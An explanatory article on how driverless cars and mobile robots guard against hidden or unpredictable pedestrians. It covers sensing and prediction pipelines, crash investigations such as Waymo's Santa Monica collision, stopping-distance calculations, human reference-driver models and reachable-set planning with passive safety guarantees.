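# How robots and automated vehicles guard against what bystanders might do

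## The problem of the person who may step out

Driverless cars, delivery robots and warehouse vehicles move among people who do not operate them. These bystanders include pedestrians, cyclists, warehouse workers and members of a household, and some of them are out of view at any moment. A machine can brake or steer once somebody is in its way. It can also take precautions earlier by slowing down, moving over or changing its plan in case somebody gets in its way.

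The standard case is a car on a residential street with vehicles parked along both kerbs. The lane ahead is clear and no pedestrian is in sight, but a child could be standing between two parked cars, about to run across. Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021) simulated such streets in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, placing parked cars at random and most of the pedestrians behind them. To judge whether someone might step out, their system used how densely the cars were parked, how many people were walking nearby and how far away the next crosswalk was.

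An occlusion is an area hidden from a vehicle's sensors by something such as a parked car. In *Overcoming Blind Spots*, Moller, Trauth and Betz (2024) start with the part of the road network within sensor range and remove whatever lies behind fixed boundaries, such as houses, or other obstacles, such as cars. The removed part is the occlusion, and the rest is the visible area. Their software recalculates both at every time step because the view changes as the car moves, and it ignores occlusions too small to hold a road user. Parked cars and sharp bends mostly hide pedestrians, while moving traffic also hides cyclists and other vehicles.

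An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving, at least under set conditions. The robotaxi company Waymo classes its ADS as Level 4 on the scale of the standards body SAE International, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A Level 4 system drives only in certain areas or conditions, but within them no person has to stand ready to take over.

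### From sensors to brakes

An ADS turns sensor signals into motion through a fixed sequence of steps. Cameras record images, while radar and lidar measure distance by timing the echoes of radio waves and laser pulses. Tracking software groups these measurements into objects, assigns each a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and follows its position and speed over time. Prediction software estimates one or more paths that each object may take over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of those predicted paths, and controllers carry out the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. The sequence then repeats. As Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) explain in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, the planner keeps working from the latest observations, so a new plan replaces the old one before the car has completed it.

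Each stage depends on the list of objects it receives from the stage before. A child hidden behind a van reflects no laser pulses and doesn't appear in the camera image, so the tracker doesn't list her, the predictor doesn't forecast her path, and the planner doesn't steer or brake to avoid her. Unless engineers add a step for unseen people, the software computes the same speed for a street with a hidden child as for an empty one.

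People can also disappear from the list after they have entered it. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BeyondSight*, using nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. They found that occlusion or sensor limits make about 30% of road users fully unobservable at any given time step. SparseDrive, a single trained network that turns camera images into a driving plan, scored 0 out of 1 at detecting these road users. This was partly because developers usually filter out the labels of anyone whom neither lidar nor radar picks up, and the usual scoring treats a correct guess about such a person as a false alarm. Adding a memory component but keeping the old labels left the score at 0, while adding both the memory and new labels raised it to 0.249. In 600 samples where a hidden road user came near the car's planned path, the rate of planned collisions fell by about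 half.

That last result comes from comparing plans with recorded traffic, not from a car responding to live events. The remedy also works only for people the sensors detected earlier. It can't help with a child who was already standing behind the van when the car turned into the street, because the system never had an entry for that child to preserve.

An automated vehicle can detect a person in plain view and still fail to predict that they will cross its path. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and discarded her movement history each time. Without that history, it predicted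 that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The design left emergencies to a human operator, who was looking down at her phone. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when it is reclassified.

Prediction software has improved a great deal since 2018, but Nyberg and colleagues note that many predictors still keep only the most likely future, which works well on ordinary streets but poorly for rare events. These predictors also often leave out people who emerge from hidden areas.

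### Hidden people, unexpected moves and unchecked places

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models a car approaching an occlusion and separates uncertainty about whether a pedestrian exists from uncertainty about the pedestrian's state and intentions. The distinction matters in practice because a machine can miss an action either by not knowing that the person is there or by misjudging what the person will do.

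In some collisions, the person was hidden from the vehicle. In February 2024, a Waymo car struck a cyclist at a San Francisco intersection after a delivery truck blocked the view. Nyberg and colleagues describe this and two other such Waymo collisions. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old who ran out between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB. In a warehouse, shelves and stacked pallets can block the view as parked cars do. *ARTOO-DARTU* (2026), a study of augmented-reality displays for people who work alongside robots, cites US workplace-safety data that link at least 180 warehouse injuries to a worker's blocked view. The figure is not a count of robot collisions, so it is evidence of little more than a hazardous layout.

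At other times the person is in full view and does something unexpected. In late August 2026 a two-year-old fell over in a San Francisco crosswalk just as a Waymo car set off from a stop sign. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that the father rushed forward with the stroller to shield her and that the car stopped about 13 feet away. The father believes he narrowly prevented a collision, while Waymo says its sensors had detected the pair and the car had already stopped before he stepped in. On either account the sensors had a clear view of the child, but her movement changed. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) simulates a similar problem in a warehouse, where a worker walks across a mobile robot's path, sometimes glancing at the robot and sometimes entirely unaware of it. Any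 plan that relies on her stopping for the robot assumes that she has noticed it.

A person may also be in a place that the machine does not check, or has stopped checking. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but about a twentieth of a second later it pulled away with her underneath and dragged her some 20 feet. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her and that the software had lost track of her just before impact, although a side camera recorded her lower legs throughout. If the car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have touched her. Once she was underneath, only a check before the car moved off could have protected her, and Koopman argues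 that the car should at least have waited for a remote operator.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, had a less serious incident of this kind in May 2025. An e-scooter rider ran into one of its stopped cars and fell beside it. The car then began to move but did not touch the rider. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 270 vehicles whose software could lose track of a person lying right next to the vehicle when it was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s.

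Machines at work and at home are designed with gaps in what they detect or respond to. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that stops when anything enters its workspace and slows to 70% of normal speed when anything enters a band reaching 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. The robot does not slow or stop for a worker one metre from the table, however fast she is walking towards it. A household robot backing out of its charging dock has the same problem if a toddler has sat down behind it and no sensor points that way.

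### Speed, distance and impact

For the child behind the parked car, the outcome depends largely on how fast the car is going when she appears. Suppose that it travels at speed v, begins to brake after a delay t, and then slows at a constant rate a. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car moving at speed v travels a distance vt during the delay t before the brakes act, then v²/(2a) while braking at deceleration a. At 20 mph (8.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², those distances are 1.8 m and 5.7 m, or 7.5 m in total.

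If the child is at a distance D that is shorter than d, the car reaches her at

v_impact = √(v² − 2a(D − vt))

This holds as long as D is longer than vt. Otherwise, the car hits her at full speed before the brakes act.

The table shows the results of both formulas at three approach speeds, for a child who appears 7 m or 10 m ahead. The deceleration of 7 m/s² is the most that Uber's test software would apply. A delay of 0.2 seconds is a quick response for an automated system. A delay of 1.0 second is how long Uber's software delayed braking in an emergency, to guard against false alarms.

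| Approach speed | Delay | Stopping distance | Impact speed, child 7 m ahead | Impact speed, child 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 0.2 s | 4.6 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 20 mph | 0.2 s | 7.5 m | 6 mph | stops in time |
| 25 mph | 0.2 s | 11.2 m | 17 mph | 9 mph |
| 15 mph | 1.0 s | 9.9 m | 14 mph | stops in time |
| 20 mph | 1.0 s | 14.7 m | 20 mph | 18 mph |
| 25 mph | 1.0 s | 20.1 m | 25 mph | 25 mph |

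Gaps this short are realistic. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains driving software on simulated pedestrians who emerge from behind obstacles at up to 2.8 m/s. At that speed, a child moves 2.2 m, enough to get from behind a parked car into the lane, while a car at 20 mph travels 7 m.

With the short delay and the child 7 m ahead, slowing from 25 to 20 mph cuts the approach speed by a fifth and the impact speed by about two thirds, from 17 mph to 6. This is because each metre of braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, 2a. The car at 25 mph starts with a squared speed of 125 m²/s², and braking removes 67, which leaves 58 and an impact speed of 7.6 m/s. The car at 20 mph starts with 80 and loses 73, because it covers less ground before the brakes act. That leaves 7, which gives an impact speed of 2.6 m/s. In general,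 a small change in approach speed changes the impact speed by (v + at)/v_impact times as much. This factor is always above 1 and grows as the car gets closer to stopping in time. It is nearly 4 at 20 mph, and at 19 mph the car would stop just short of the child.

Reacting faster helps too, and at 25 mph the shorter delay cuts the stopping distance by almost 9 m. But if the child is 7 m ahead, the quick-reacting car travelling at 25 mph hits her at 17 mph, while the car travelling at 15 mph that takes a full second to start braking hits her at 14 mph.

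Real cars can brake better or worse than these figures assume. Police in Tempe found that Uber's car could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road, well above the software's limit. But both formulas assume that the brakes reach full force at once, and Uber's software let deceleration build by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Koç and colleagues tie maximum deceleration to road friction, so rain lengthens every distance in the table. The scripted driver in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* has a delay of 0.5 seconds and brakes at up to 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 9.5 m at 20 mph. It also slows down before it reaches the occlusion and holds the lower speed until somebody appears.

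The same arithmetic can show when a car had enough room to stop. In Tempe, 3.9 seconds before impact, Uber's car was 74 m from the point of collision and moving at 45 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 33 m with the short delay, or 49 m with the long one. When the software placed the woman in the car's path, roughly 22 m remained, and braking alone would have taken 27 m.

A car takes about 9 seconds to pass a 100-metre row of parked cars at 25 mph, 11 seconds at 20 and 15 seconds at 15. A few extra seconds are worth accepting where a child is likely to appear, but many city streets are lined with parked cars, and any pedestrian in view could stumble, turn back or start to run. Moller and colleagues caution that a car which drives too defensively disrupts the traffic around it. If the car allowed for every place that every person could physically reach, it would often have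 no room left to move. Its designer therefore has to choose which of a person's possible actions the car should act on, and how much delay and disruption to accept.

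## Precaution and reaction are different abilities

In 2022, Waymo safety researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues gave separate names to precaution and last-moment reaction in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They use "conflict avoidance" for steps that keep a driver out of trouble, such as leaving a longer gap, allowing for blocked views and obeying the speed limit, and "collision avoidance" for the urgent braking or steering a driver needs just before a likely crash.

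In the simulations, a manoeuvre counted as collision avoidance if the car braked harder than 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) or turned faster than 8.3 degrees per second. If the car avoided a collision with gentler braking and steering, that counted as conflict avoidance alone. The approach speed therefore affects whether a conflict happens at all. If a child runs out 10 m ahead, a fast car has to brake at full force, while a slow one can stop with ordinary braking.

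The same researchers distinguish the "initiator" of a crash, who does something surprising, from the "responder", who has to deal with it. Neither label implies fault. A car that encounters a running child is a responder, and it can prepare before she appears.

### Sixteen conflicts in Arizona

Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and vehicle data. The researchers then simulated the crashes with Waymo's ADS in place of one of the original drivers. The ADS was the responder in 39 simulations, and in 16 of those it entered a conflict and had to brake or swerve urgently.

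The researchers ran the 16 conflicts a second time with NIEON, a computer model of a human driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict". NIEON's response time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that something unexpected is happening. Waymo estimated that rate from recordings of real driving. The model then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², and it can also swerve left or right. Its attention never lapses, and the researchers describe it as a driver "that does not exist in the human population".

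The ADS prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, the ADS cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. The ADS also had the lower injury risk in all 16 cases. The comparison used 2022 software and crashes from one Arizona suburb, and the results differed by only two prevented crashes, so it is now useful mainly as an example of the method.

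In that method, NIEON starts driving only when the conflict begins, with the speed and position the ADS had at that moment. Scanlon and colleagues say they did this to measure reactions separately from everything else, which is sensible. But the 84% therefore includes the benefit of Waymo's own approach to each conflict. The figure is an estimate of how well an attentive person would do after taking over from the ADS at the last moment. If the ADS arrived too fast, NIEON did too, and the comparison could not reveal the mistake.

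The Chandler results also suggest that the comparison with NIEON leaves out many of the crashes that precaution prevents. The ADS avoided 32 (82%) of the 39 collisions in which it was the responder. It needed urgent manoeuvres in 12 of those and avoided the other 20 without any, so precaution in the broad sense prevented more of these crashes than reaction did. Some of the 20 may have been avoided simply because the ADS obeyed the speed limit, which counts as conflict avoidance and which drivers in fatal crashes often fail to do. None of the 20 could be included in the comparison, because they contained no conflict for NIEON to respond to.

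### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street in Santa Monica, California. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. In the oncoming lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at Pearl Street. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She moved forward, then ran across the road between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it.

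The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph, according to the NTSB, whose investigators used video from the car and a school security camera. It braked and struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. A Waymo employee in Michigan who assists the cars remotely called the emergency services.

The spot was in a school zone with a speed limit of 25 mph. A stricter 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

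Waymo is the only source for the impact speed. According to its post from the following week, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo adds that a "fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

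The two federal agencies differ on why the SUV that hid the girl was stopped. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation five days after the crash, describes her running towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several other double-parked vehicles. The NTSB, which had the videos, reported in March that the SUV was queuing at a stop sign. Double-parked cars outside a school are a stronger warning that children are getting out than a queue at a junction. But on either account, the Waymo car had just let a passenger out in front of the school at drop-off time.

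Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. NHTSA is instead investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the nearby school and the children around. The agency also plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at such times and whether they keep to posted speed limits.

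Neither investigation appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account on 3 March. On 9 November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report mainly about a separate inquiry, mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gave no outcome.

### When is a crash unavoidable?

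Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a Zoox robotaxi hit the driver's door of a parked Cadillac near 15th and Mission Streets in San Francisco. The Cadillac's driver was getting out, and the impact smashed his hand, his manager told Mission Local (2026). Zoox said that he had suddenly opened the door into the robotaxi's path, and that the robotaxi had identified the opening door and tried to avoid it, but contact was "unavoidable".

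Waymo's post doesn't use that word. However, Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, reads both companies as arguing that their cars did the best that physics allowed. For Santa Monica, the argument needs three premises:

1. The girl came into view only when the car was already close.
2. From that moment, the car braked about as hard as a car can.
3. A careful driver would have arrived at the same place at the same speed.

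If all three are true, a careful driver would have hit her too. If only the first two are true, the crash was unavoidable once she appeared, but the car may still have been going faster than it should have been.

The evidence for her late appearance is fairly good. She left her vehicle on the far side and came out from behind a tall SUV, which both agencies place between her and the car. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, still wants Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The evidence for the hard braking comes mostly from Waymo. The NTSB confirms that the car braked, but its preliminary account doesn't give a deceleration rate or an impact speed.

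Waymo offers no evidence about how a careful driver would have approached. Its 14 mph figure is for a person "in this same situation", which already includes the car's 17 mph speed and its position on the road. Waymo's post doesn't name the model behind the figure, but Koopman takes the reasoning to be similar to NIEON, which adopts the ADS's speed and position by design. Such a comparison can show that the ADS reacted faster than an attentive person would have, but not that an attentive person would have been driving at 17 mph, because it assumes that speed from the start.

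Koopman rejects this assumption. He considers it ordinary for a child to step out between vehicles at school drop-off, and thinks the presence of schoolchildren should have made any driver take extra care. He would compare the car with a "careful and competent human driver", a phrase also used as a legal standard. Such a driver adjusts to the risks in view before any child appears. He accepts that models such as NIEON are useful, but not as the only test of whether a vehicle drove negligently. In the Axios report, he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He also suggests that a careful driver might have taken another route.

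His argument also applies to the Zoox collision, though the useful precaution there may have been to move over. A driver who sees someone finish parking on a busy shopping street can expect the door to open, and can slow down or keep further left in the lane. If the gap between the two cars is wider than the open door, nobody has to react. Koopman concedes that he doesn't know whether there was any such warning, since Zoox has not released its video.

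Several points favor Waymo. The car was going 8 mph below the limit, and the girl had crossed away from the guard. Its quick braking probably spared her a much harder blow, even if the car should have approached more slowly. Studying reactions separately is also reasonable, because an engineer who changes the approach and the reaction together can't tell which one altered the result. Koopman makes a plausible case that careful drivers would have gone slower, but he gives no measurements of how fast such drivers actually pass a queue of cars outside a school, which researchers could collect with a roadside speed camera.

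The 17 mph is also hard to interpret. The software may have limited the car's speed because of the school. But the car had just turned out of a junction where it had been standing, and a car that pulls away at a gentle 1 m/s² reaches 17 mph after 29 m, roughly the length of a five-car queue, so it may still have been accelerating towards 25 mph when she ran out. Waymo's post doesn't include the car's planned speed, which would settle the matter.

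### How much slower would have been enough?

The stopping formula gives a rough answer. The arithmetic below is illustrative and not a reconstruction, because it takes Waymo's speeds as exact and treats the girl as a fixed obstacle.

If the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, braking reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking from the same point would have stopped a car travelling at √253 mph, or about 15.9 mph, just as it reached her. This result doesn't depend on how hard the car braked.

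A delay before the brakes act changes the answer only a little. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and NIEON's maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s², the girl must have been about 4.6 m ahead when the car detected her, and the highest safe approach speed is 16.1 mph. With a delay of half a second, it is 16.3 mph. By Waymo's figures, the car was going about 1 mph too fast to stop in time.

If the modelled human driver braked as hard as the ADS and hit the girl at 14 mph, the same method implies that the driver began to brake at 0.45 seconds, about a quarter of a second later than the ADS. The table shows the outcome for each at lower approach speeds, with the girl still 4.6 m ahead.

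| Approach speed | ADS (0.2 s delay) | Modelled human (0.45 s delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits her at 6 mph | hits her at 14 mph |
| 16 mph | stops just in time | hits her at 12 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | hits her at 10 mph |
| 14 mph | stops in time | hits her at 7 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | hits her at 3 mph |
| 12 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

A human driver approaching at 13 to 14 mph would have hit her no harder than the Waymo car did, despite reacting more slowly. So Waymo's claim that its car did better than an attentive human holds only if that human would have been driving faster than this. If the 15 mph zone had extended another 40 feet and the car had kept to the limit, the car would have stopped about half a metre short of her.

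If the ADS had been travelling below about 13 mph, it could have stopped without braking harder than 0.5 g. By the threshold that Scanlon and colleagues used, there would have been no conflict, and so nothing to compare with NIEON. This kind of test therefore never records the best possible outcome of a careful approach, which is that no conflict occurs.

The formula simplifies the real encounter. The girl came from the car's left and was struck by its right front corner, so she had already crossed most of its width. A car arriving a moment later might have missed her even without stopping. But a slower car would have passed that spot at a different time, and another child might have run out at a worse moment. Because a planner can't control when children run out, the table keeps the distance at 4.6 m and shows how much a lower speed would help any child who appears at that distance.

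The calculation shows that a small precaution, which a careful driver might take outside a school, could have changed the result. It does not prove that 15 mph was the right speed. A shorter gap would have required a lower speed, and at 2 m even a car travelling at 10 mph would have touched her.

### A reference driver that might slow down first

In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD ("Reference Driver"), a new model of a human driver developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also models what the person would do and how that choice could change as the situation develops.

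The model repeats a short cycle. It first estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from the size of the vehicle's image on a driver's retina and how quickly that image grows. People don't notice very slow growth, so the model ignores it too. The resulting "belief" is a set of sample positions and speeds, which are more spread out when the estimate is less certain.

Next, the model projects each sample forward to get a range of possible paths. It favours paths that obey the rules of the road, such as staying in lane, until the other vehicle starts to break those rules. Then it calculates how badly its current plan would turn out across those paths. The researchers call this quantity "surprise", because a bad outcome is one that the driver neither wants nor expects. Surprise adds up over time, and the model keeps to its current plan until the total crosses a threshold.

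Once enough surprise has accumulated, the model draws up a limited number of new plans and picks the best. A plan scores higher if it prevents a collision or makes one less severe, keeps up speed, stays in lane, avoids harsh braking and leaves a safety margin. It also scores higher if it provides useful information, for example by giving the driver a better view. In one simulated case, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake pedal, a total of 1.4 seconds.

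Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict: a car ahead that brakes hard, an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line, and a car that turns out of a side road without yielding. They tuned the model by hand on the braking and drifting cases and then left it unchanged for the turning car. In the turning case, the model's typical response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

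The model also reproduced people's failures. When the oncoming car drifted over at an intermediate angle, most of the human drivers crashed, apparently because they couldn't tell which way it would go. The model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 52%. A close match to ordinary drivers is good evidence that the model behaves like a person, but weaker evidence for Waymo's description of ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver, since the people in the simulator weren't chosen for being careful.

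Whether ReD could settle the argument over Santa Monica depends on what it does before a conflict begins. Waymo says in its announcement that ReD "can model proactive avoidance" and can show how a competent driver anticipates risks. The design allows for this because the model favors plans that keep a safety margin and improve its view.

The published comparisons with human drivers did not test whether ReD takes precautions as people do. In all three, the researchers set up an encounter in which another vehicle was about to cause a conflict. They measured what happened afterwards, but did not measure whether the model slowed down in advance where a careful person would. Removing the model's credit for gathering information hardly changed the results. Waymo's claim still has some basis, because a supplement reports that this credit matters when the driver's view is limited, and an earlier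 model that ReD builds on dealt with driving around occlusions.

All the tests also involved cars. Schumann and colleagues say the model needs further work before it can represent how drivers perceive a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side, or reason fully about several road users hidden behind obstacles. A driver outside the school in Santa Monica would have needed to do both.

A direct test would start ReD well before the conflict, at the turn onto 24th Street, and let it choose its own speed past the queue. Researchers could then compare that speed with the speeds of careful drivers on similar streets at drop-off time. If they instead started ReD at 17 mph when the girl appeared, it would begin at the speed the ADS had chosen, as NIEON does, and its more realistic reactions would not show whether the car should have slowed down before she appeared.

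## Possible actions: planning for everything a person could do

A planner can choose its speed past a queue of cars by working out everywhere a hidden person could get to in the next few seconds, then picking a speed that is safe wherever the person turns up. This doesn't require a model of how careful drivers behave. Engineers use the term "reachable set" for all the places a person or vehicle could be at a given time, under stated limits on speed and acceleration.

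The simplest limit is a top speed. After τ seconds, someone who can run at up to v_p in any direction could be anywhere within a distance v_pτ of her starting point. For a child with a top speed of 2.8 m/s, that is a disc with a radius of 1.4 m after half a second and 5.6 m after two seconds. If the sensors haven't detected her, the planner has no starting point to use, so it draws a disc around every hidden spot and merges them. If H is the occlusion, the reachable set is

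R(τ) = {p : |p − h| ≤ v_pτ for some h in H}

In *Occlusion-Aware MPC for Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation with Unseen Dynamic Obstacles*, Firoozi, Mir and colleagues build this set from a robot's lidar scan. If the measured distance jumps between two neighbouring laser beams, a nearby object is blocking the view, and the line from the near point to the far point marks the edge of the hidden area. Anybody hidden there has to cross that line to come out. The software surrounds the line with a capsule (a rectangle with rounded ends) and widens it at each step of the plan by the furthest a pedestrian could move in that time.

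A reachable set contains no probabilities. A sprint into the road, which is rare, counts for as much as a stroll along the pavement.

### A safe speed past a parked car

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, use this idea to derive a speed limit for a car passing parked vehicles. They assume that every occlusion large enough to hide a person hides one who is about to cross. The derivation below is a simplified version of theirs.

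Let w be the sideways gap between a hidden child and the strip of road the car will drive over. She is already running at her top speed v_p when she comes into view, so she enters the strip after time w/v_p. As in the stopping formula, the car has speed v, delay t and deceleration a.

If she appears at least vt + v²/(2a) ahead, the car can stop short of her. If she appears closer than that, the front of the car has to get past her crossing point before she arrives. The hardest case is a car that is only just too close to stop. At a steady speed its front needs t + v/(2a) seconds to reach the crossing point, which is the stopping distance divided by v. The car can therefore always either stop or get past if

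t + v/(2a) ≤ w/v_p

which is the same as

v ≤ 2a(w/v_p − t)

If the gap is 1.5 m and the child runs at 2.8 m/s, she reaches the car's path in 0.54 seconds. If the car decelerates at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, its highest safe speed is 4.7 m/s, or 10.5 mph.

This limit protects her only from the front of the car, because she could still run into its side as it passes. To rule out any contact, the whole car would have to clear the crossing point before she got there. For a car of length L, that adds L/v to the time needed, making the total at least t + √(2L/a). For a car 4.7 m long, the minimum is 1.36 seconds, in which the child covers 3.8 m. If the gap is narrower than that, no steady speed rules out contact. Slowing down doesn't help, because a slow car spends longer beside the gap.

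### At rest when contact occurs

Even a parked robot cannot prevent someone from walking into it. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) add a mathematical reason why a planner can't promise to avoid all contact. When a person's intentions are unknown, the disc of places they could reach keeps growing until it covers the robot's whole surroundings and leaves no collision-free path. They conclude that it is "better [to] guarantee less than guarantee nothing", and settle for passive safety, meaning that the robot is at rest if contact occurs. Their robot enters only states from which at least one way of braking would stop it before any collision.

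For the car passing the parked vehicle, passive safety means coming to rest before the child can reach its path. Stopping takes t + v/a seconds, so the condition is

v ≤ a(w/v_p − t)

This is exactly half the earlier limit, or 5.3 mph in the example. The earlier limit also assumed that she runs straight across, while the passive limit holds whichever way she runs, because she can't reach any part of the car's path in less than w/v_p.

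The table gives both limits for two running speeds, with the same delay and braking as before. The slower speed, about 5 km/h, is that of the child dummy in tests by Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast.

| Gap | Child's top speed | Limit for stopping or getting the front past | Limit for being at rest before contact |
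|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.4 m/s | 16.1 mph | 8.1 mph |
| 1.0 m | 2.8 m/s | 4.9 mph | 2.5 mph |
| 1.5 m | 1.4 m/s | 27.3 mph | 13.6 mph |
| 1.5 m | 2.8 m/s | 10.5 mph | 5.3 mph |
| 2.0 m | 1.4 m/s | 38.5 mph | 19.2 mph |
| 2.0 m | 2.8 m/s | 16.1 mph | 8.1 mph |

If the child's speed doubles, the limit falls by more than half, because the car's delay stays the same while her running time shrinks. Graubohm and colleagues similarly found in simulations that a car has to drive much slower to avoid these collisions, even without worst-case assumptions.

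Passive safety guarantees less than its name may suggest. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, note that a passively safe robot can still stop somewhere dangerous and leave others no way to avoid it. A delivery robot that halts across a cycle lane, just in front of a fast cyclist, satisfies the definition. The stationary Zoox car that the e-scooter rider ran into satisfied it too. The definition also doesn't cover what the machine does after contact, such as moving off while the rider is lying beside it.

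Firoozi and colleagues defend the standard by arguing that a pedestrian who hits a stopped car is at fault and is unlikely to suffer a major injury. The point about injury is reasonable for a child on foot but much less so for a cyclist riding at 15 mph.

Mitsch and colleagues prove a stronger property, "passive friendly safety", for a broad class of robot controllers. The robot must be able to stop in time and leave other road users enough room to avoid it. To calculate that room, the designer needs a minimum for how hard they can brake and a maximum for how long they take to react. Both figures are plausible for a cyclist, but nobody could give a dependable maximum reaction time for a toddler.

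They also define a version for robots that can't sense in every direction, which makes the robot responsible for collisions at its front and sides, and others responsible for running into it from behind. This is fair while the robot drives forwards, but it would be a poor standard for a household robot backing out of its charging dock towards a toddler.

### Ending every plan in a stop

A robot that replans many times a second could still reach a position where its next search finds no safe plan. Firoozi and colleagues prevent this by requiring every plan to end with the robot standing still. Their planner uses model predictive control. It computes the best sequence of movements over a short horizon, carries out only the first, then takes a new lidar scan and computes again. The robot may overlap one of the growing capsules only while stationary, which is the passive safety condition.

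They prove that a robot that starts with a safe plan will have one at every later step. Suppose the robot has a safe ten-step plan whose last step is to stay where it is. After it carries out the first step, it can reuse the other nine and add one more step of standing still. The nine old steps are still safe because a new scan can only narrow down where people might be at any given moment. A hidden person has to be in both the area predicted earlier and the area the new scan leaves open, and the overlap is never larger than the earlier prediction. The added step is safe because the robot isn't moving.

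The robot rarely carries out the planned stop, because a later scan has usually shown more of the area and the planner has replaced the plan before braking would begin.

Firoozi and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, fitted with a lidar. The simulated robot moved at up to 2 m/s and planned one second ahead. At a blind corner, an ordinary planner cut close to the inside wall, while theirs first steered away from the wall and took a wider turn. In a simulated space with several obstacles, they raised the assumed top speed of hidden pedestrians from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.7 m/s, and the robot kept further from the hidden areas each time. The TurtleBot also took wider turns around a corner, a square obstacle and a triangular one. In simulation, their planner took 0.037 seconds per step on average, which is fast enough for a robot that replans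 ten times a second. The ordinary planner took 0.023 seconds.

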